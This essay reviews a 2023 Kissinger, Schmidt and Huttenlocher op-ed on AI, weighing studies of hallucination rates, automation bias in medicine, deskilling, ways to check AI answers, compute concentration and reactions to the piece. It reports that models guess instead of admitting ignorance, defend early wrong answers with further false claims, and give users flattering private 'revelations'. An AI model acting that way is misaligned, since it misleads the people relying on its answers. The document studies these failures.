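Models also differ in how many questions they get right, and a cautious one may get fewer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and Argon got 50% right with a rate of 15%. That works out to about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-6 Astra and 7 or 8 for Argon. Their overall scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, were almost identical at 43 and 42.

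Which model is better depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a bad answer loses little from GPT-6 Astra's guesses and gains 13 correct answers. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry in the op-ed about people who can't, and those people would be safer with Argon.

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that afternoon. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Its test uses deliberately hard recall questions, so its rates don't measure how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use.

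Progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests to penalise wrong answers, because they thought a few separate hallucination tests would change little. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including its hallucination test among the nine that count towards its overall ranking, though GPT-6.2 Astra still came second in that ranking.

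### Do people notice the errors?

A few months after the op-ed appeared, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) published *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment on almost exactly its question about doctors and scan-reading software. They had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82% of cases right when the suggestion was correct but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from 80% to 20%.

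In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly split 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors received six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. One group saw only sound advice, while the other saw advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases had planted errors, the gap on those was probably about twice as large.

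All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes training will solve the problem, although without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can say how much the course helped.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the gap is hard to interpret. Some doctors in the second group must have shown automation bias, following bad advice when they would have judged the case correctly on their own. Others would have got the case wrong unaided, so their mistakes reflect the lack of the good advice that the first group received, not automation bias. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a doctor would tolerate from a real product. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but people might be less alert to them.

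Another example comes from AI research. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is only about 1% of the papers, but the reviewers were experts on this technology, and anyone can find such errors with a search engine.

### Do people lose the skill?

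The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the system and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

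A drop of six points within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study can't establish that, because it compares two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout. The patients may have differed between the periods. The centres were also much busier in the second, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 before, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Such explanations are more credible because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The study also did not follow the doctors for long enough to show whether the decline lasted.

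In the op-ed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry most about the young, who may never acquire a skill at all. The evidence for this concern is stronger. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those who had only their books and notes. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the students who had used it did 17% worse than the others. They had apparently used it to get answers. The exam followed soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what years of chatbot use would do.

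### Checking an answer one could not have produced

The op-ed calls for a "sophisticated dialectic" for interrogating AI but offers no procedure. People have four main ways to check an AI's answer without already knowing the correct one, and each fails in different circumstances.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher used the simplest check, tracing the sources, when they looked for the six references. This quickly exposes invented references. It works less well when a source exists but doesn't support the claim, so the reader has to open it and find the passage. A real source may also be wrong. The authors point out that malicious actors are filling the internet with manufactured "facts", which a model that searches the web can then cite.

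A user can also check an answer by working it out another way. This works best for calculations and computer code, and in mathematics a proof checker can verify a proof completely. Asking the same model again is a weaker check. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, which would have shown any user that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. A different model gives a better second opinion, though it was probably trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistake.

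It also helps to check a doubtful claim outside the conversation that produced it. Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that models often defend an early wrong answer with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own mistakes and ChatGPT 67%, so the check still misses some. Both models are long out of date.

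When people can't retrace how a machine reached an answer, they can still test the predictions that follow from it. The halicin researchers did this to work out how the drug kills bacteria. This method is the closest to Enlightenment science, and it works on a result from any source. But a wrong theory can make some correct predictions, and many tests come too late. For example, a government may learn that it followed bad advice on deterrence only when deterrence fails.

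Finally, a user can ask the model how sure it is. This takes little effort but is the least reliable of the four. Kalai's birthday prompt included an instruction to respond only if the model knew the answer, and the model still gave three wrong dates. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if somebody has checked that such answers are right about nine times in ten.

### What the authors asked for

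Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher rely mainly on training people in "concerted skepticism", but they don't discuss its drawback. Most advice from a good system is correct, so a doctor who distrusts all of it loses the benefit while avoiding the errors. People need to know which answers to doubt, and the 20-hour course in Pakistan evidently didn't teach that well enough. The habit of tracing the source of any claim that matters is less ambitious than a new dialectic but much easier to teach.

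Their advice on education holds up better. They want teachers to use AI to teach by questioning, which they think could make learning faster and more individual, and to teach pupils how to converse with it responsibly. In the Turkish experiment, another group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints designed with teachers instead of full answers. They did 127% better than the book-only group in practice sessions but only about as well in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm without improving learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results at Harvard, though over only two lessons. Physics students there learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Neither experiment measured whether students got better at questioning the AI, the skill the op-ed emphasises most.

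Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also wrote that ChatGPT "needs to know and convey what it doesn't know". This is their most practical request, because a developer can meet it once for millions of users without training any of them. Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows that a leading model can come close on hard factual questions. But developers don't always put this first. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in October, answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon but had a hallucination rate of 11%. In November Google replaced Argon in its Gemini app with Neon, which *3x the speed and 60% of the cost* (Constantin, 2026) presented as an advance in speed and price.

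Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also ask which questions people should reserve for human thought, but they don't answer. Because checking has limits, people might start with decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and that they must make before any check could expose the mistake.

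## Their political forecasts and proposals, and how readers responded

In their 2023 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher forecast that the world might have only a small number of very large AI models over the next decade, and that very few people would decide how these widely used models worked. Training a large model is expensive, and few organisations could afford it, but running one afterwards is cheap by comparison. They therefore expected each developer to train one model and sell subscriptions to thousands of people and businesses.

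The authors expected political leadership to go to those who controlled the machines, a small group within each society and a few superpowers internationally. After a "transitional stage", older models would become cheaper, and power might start to spread through society and among states.

### The billion-dollar model

The figure behind this forecast, "north of $1 billion per model", was unsourced and much too high for early 2023. In April of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing cost about $78 million for GPT-4 and about $191 million for Google's later Gemini Ultra. Salaries and abandoned experiments would add to those estimates, but probably not enough to bring either to $1 billion.

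Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* (2026), a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is less than half of what the op-ed gave as the price of one model.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were wrong about what AI cost when they wrote, but right about the direction in which costs were moving. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times its 2023 rate. That figure includes running models for customers, so it isn't the cost of a single model, but very few organisations can spend at that rate.

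### A few superpowers

Data centre capacity is concentrated in the United States and China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put US capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of the year and China's at over 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. The two countries therefore have roughly 70% of the total, although many of these data centres do ordinary computing and not AI.

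Comparing AI capacity in gigawatts overstates China's position, because its chips do less computing with the same electricity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI sites. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or anywhere from 3% to 12% given the uncertainty about Horinger.

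Comparing two buildings isn't enough to compare two countries, but chip production shows a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They blame US export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up.

In their February 2023 op-ed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that imperialism might focus on "acquiring and monopolizing data". They did not foresee that advanced chips would be the main object of the rivalry between the US and China, as they have been since, although the US government had restricted chip exports to China four months earlier, in October 2022.

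### Cheaper models, same owners

Prices have fallen as the authors expected, but much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold drop in a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

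Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, commenting on their post, added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so a subsidy may explain part of the fall. Even a large subsidy would leave most of a 725-fold drop unexplained.

In that example, though, the price fell because OpenAI, which also owns o3, released a new model that could do the same work for far less. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that rival models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear. Falling prices let more people use AI without giving them any control over it.

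Control spreads more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and keep it. Such open-weight models are not far behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap depends on the task, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was China's GLM-5.3. All such comparisons leave out models that companies keep for their own use.

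The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but people can run smaller ones at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

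Few people expected this in 2023. The investor Elad Gil also predicted a handful of dominant companies, with cheap alternatives about two generations behind, in a forecast that Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #2* summarised a week after the op-ed. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, so two generations then meant a long time.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were therefore broadly right that power would both concentrate and spread. They expected it to concentrate first and spread later, but it has done both at once. The spread is also less secure than the concentration. Nobody can take back published weights, but Moonshot and Amazon have no duty to publish the next set, and their users could not afford to train a replacement.

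### "Mystic religiosity"

The authors also thought people might come to revere AI. They wrote that an "unknowable and apparently omniscient instrument" could revive mystic religiosity, and that groups might obey an authority whose reasoning they could not inspect. They cited the mass ideologies of the 20th century as a precedent. They suggested that a third way of knowing the world, besides reason and faith, might emerge, and asked what would become of democracy.

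The precedent is poor. Fascist and communist rulers published their doctrines at great length, and many people obeyed because they were afraid of the police. The oracle at Delphi would have been a better comparison. Greek cities consulted it voluntarily, on matters as serious as war, though they could not check how the priestess reached her answers.

The evidence from 2025 that people treat chatbots as spiritual authorities is thin. In May, Rolling Stone published accounts from people whose partners or relatives had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that it was revealing cosmic truths or had chosen them for a mission. These anecdotes don't show how common such beliefs are. In September, the New York Times reported that Bible Chat, a Christian app, had more than 30 million downloads. Downloads are weak evidence of reverence, though, because someone who asks an app to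 explain a psalm may regard it as a reference book.

By contrast, a Pew Research Center survey that year found that 73% of US adults thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. People may behave differently in private, but the survey offers little evidence that a religious revival is starting.

The anecdotes don't quite match the forecast either. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher feared that masses of people would obey one authority. In the Rolling Stone accounts, each person received a private revelation, often a flattering one. Such revelations can wreck a marriage, but a chatbot that tells every user something different is unlikely to start a mass movement. It could start one if its owner made it give everyone the same message, so who controls the chatbot is a more urgent question than whether people worship it.

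### A commission, and norms before laws

The authors' proposals are much less developed than their warnings. In their 2021 Wall Street Journal op-ed, they called for a US commission administered by the government and staffed by "many thinkers in many domains." They did not say who would appoint the commissioners, what powers the commission would have or when it would report.

Congress had already ordered the creation of a broadly similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee, in a law that took effect in January 2021, ten months before the op-ed. The Commerce Department appointed the committee's first 27 members in April 2022, from universities, companies and non-profit groups. The committee could advise the president but not make rules.

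In June 2023 Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced a bill in the House of Representatives for a National AI Commission. Its 20 members, half chosen by each party, would have recommended how to regulate AI. The commission was closer to what the op-ed had described, but Congress did not pass the bill. ChatGPT had by then made AI a subject for every legislator, so the bill could have been introduced without the op-ed's influence.

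The 2023 op-ed doesn't repeat the call for a commission. Its best-known recommendation is that "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement" will be necessary to contain society's reliance on machines "as arbiters of reality". On this narrow point the authors are right, because a legislature can't order people to doubt what they read. Out of context, the phrase about norms reads like Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, asking governments to leave the industry alone.

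Elsewhere in the piece they go beyond norms and call for limits on AI's use that vary with the type of technology and the setting. They also want the people who govern the machines to be accountable, and they mention regulation as one of the pressures on big platforms to label and sort false content. But they never say which limits should have the force of law. A hospital that buys software to read scans would learn from the op-ed that limits should apply, but not what they are or who would enforce them.

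California and New York have since passed laws regulating AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

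These laws don't conflict with the authors' preference for norms, because they regulate companies, not the public's habits. But they show how much the authors left out. A reader who wants to challenge an AI system needs information that only its developer has, and cultural norms have not usually been enough to make companies publish what they want to keep private.

### Celebration or panic?

Readers disagreed about whether the 2023 op-ed was enthusiastic or alarmed about AI. The philosopher Michael Peters thought it was enthusiastic, and wrote that a new technology had rarely met "such an enthusiastic response" in the opening essay of Peters, Jackson and colleagues (2023), *AI and the future of humanity*, a collection for the journal Educational Philosophy and Theory. Gizmodo's writer thought Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were stirring up "an AI panic". Both readings have support in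 the text, where the three describe AI as "a glory to the human mind" but also say it may end in domination or anarchy.

Two days after the op-ed appeared, Roger Berkowitz, who runs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, called it "an important essay" in *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023). He went further than the op-ed, arguing that knowledge will again be beyond human reach, as it was when it belonged to God, and that people will be at the mercy of systems they can't understand unless they merge their brains with computers. The op-ed leaves more room for human reason, and later evidence supports that view, since grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without any such merger.

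One venture capitalist praised the piece warmly but wished the authors had left out the passage on quantum physics.

Gene Veith, a Lutheran writer, considered the paragraph on mystic religiosity the most important, but in Patheos' *The Revolution of ChatGPT* he judged the danger "at least somewhat overblown". He reasoned that a chatbot can't run experiments, so it could summarise current knowledge but not add to it or challenge it. That was sensible in early 2023, but it no longer holds now that AI has settled open problems in mathematics. His worry that people would believe the machine because of its apparent authority, without being able to check where its claims came from, has held up better.

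Peters, who taught at Beijing Normal University, applied the same point to science as a whole. He argued that scientists used to justify a result in the process of reaching it, but with ChatGPT they have to justify it afterwards. He called the op-ed's statements "massive epistemological claims" that needed intense scrutiny, but he scrutinised them little himself. He also quoted its advice on teaching at length. Because he was writing in English for an international journal, his essay is better evidence that the op-ed reached philosophers of education than that it was debated within China.

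The hostile responses were funnier and addressed the argument less. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* called the three authors "The AI Stooges" and questioned what a 99-year-old diplomat could know about chatbots. It described Schmidt as arguably the best qualified of them on technology, overlooking Huttenlocher, the AI researcher. Gizmodo also mocked ChatGPT for failing at elementary arithmetic. That objection became outdated even sooner than its claim that engineers had already explained the system.

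On the podcast This Machine Kills, Sadowski and Ongweso criticised the tone, which their show notes describe as reverence "tempered by vague warnings of risk and responsibility". This criticism is stronger than it first appears. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warn that ChatGPT's fluency creates "a kind of magical atmosphere" and encourages people to accept whatever it produces, but they then call it apparently omniscient and capable of altering reality. Plainer descriptions would be better for teaching the public to be sceptical.

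Sadowski and Ongweso also list Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman's essay *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. That essay reviews Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's 2021 book and was published before ChatGPT existed, so it is not a response to this op-ed.

### Chomsky's opposite view

Twelve days after the op-ed, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued nearly the opposite in a New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They called programs like ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and denied that these were an intellectual advance. Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, later compared the two pieces in *The Silicon-Tongued Devil*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He noted that Kissinger was an old enemy of Chomsky's, and that "in a weird way" Chomsky shared his view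 of how much was at stake. Kissinger wanted policymakers to get ahead of the change, whereas Chomsky, in Weatherby's reading, barely admitted that anything meaningful was happening.

Both camps also say that a language model gives answers without explanations, but they disagree about what such an answer is worth when it is correct. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher consider it knowledge that people do not yet understand. Chomsky and colleagues argue that it isn't even good science. Someone who predicts that an apple will fall may be right, but an explanation must also include what would have happened otherwise, in this case that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They call prediction without such an explanation "pseudoscience", even when it succeeds.

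This distinction is useful, but Chomsky and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from it. They held that machine learning systems cannot bring understanding and that their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious". A mathematical proof, unlike a prediction or a correlation, gives the reasons why a statement must be true, and AI has now produced proofs that experts simplified and learned from.

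Their own example was also weaker than the op-ed's test of six references. They suggested that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, but they didn't report testing this, whereas Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher typed in their question and looked up the results.

ChatGPT's balanced answers about Russia impressed Kissinger and his co-authors. Watumull got a similarly balanced reply when he asked whether it would be moral to transform Mars for human settlement, but he and his co-authors saw moral indifference in it and compared it to "the banality of evil". Both groups gave too little weight to the simpler explanation that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid taking sides on controversial questions.

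### Does Schmidt's money matter?

Gizmodo's most serious charge was that Schmidt had "the most to gain from an AI panic". He had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress to spend more on AI to counter China, and he reportedly had investments in military AI companies. CNBC had reported in October 2022 that he invested in AI start-ups while running the commission. He was still a large shareholder in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Journal's author notes list his former jobs at Google but none of this.

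Schmidt's financial interest doesn't make the op-eds' arguments false. Whether people can learn from AlphaZero, or whether doctors follow bad advice from software, depends on experiments that Schmidt had no part in. The forecast about power doesn't obviously serve him either. The authors warn that commercial motives will take precedence over long-range thinking and that a small group may control the best machines, and Schmidt belonged to that group more than almost any of their readers did. Investors do gain when the public believes a technology will change everything, but they gain less when the public is told to distrust its answers.

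Schmidt's investments in AI matter more where the op-eds offer no argument and readers have only the authors' judgement to go on. The op-eds state that AI's advance is inevitable, which makes slowing it down seem pointless, without defending the claim. They give a training cost several times too high, which makes the field look closed to newcomers, and they leave open which limits on AI should be law. None of this proves bad faith, and the cost figure may have been a careless guess. But readers deciding how far to trust an unsupported statement about the AI industry would want to know that one of the authors was investing in it, and the Journal could have told them in one more sentence.
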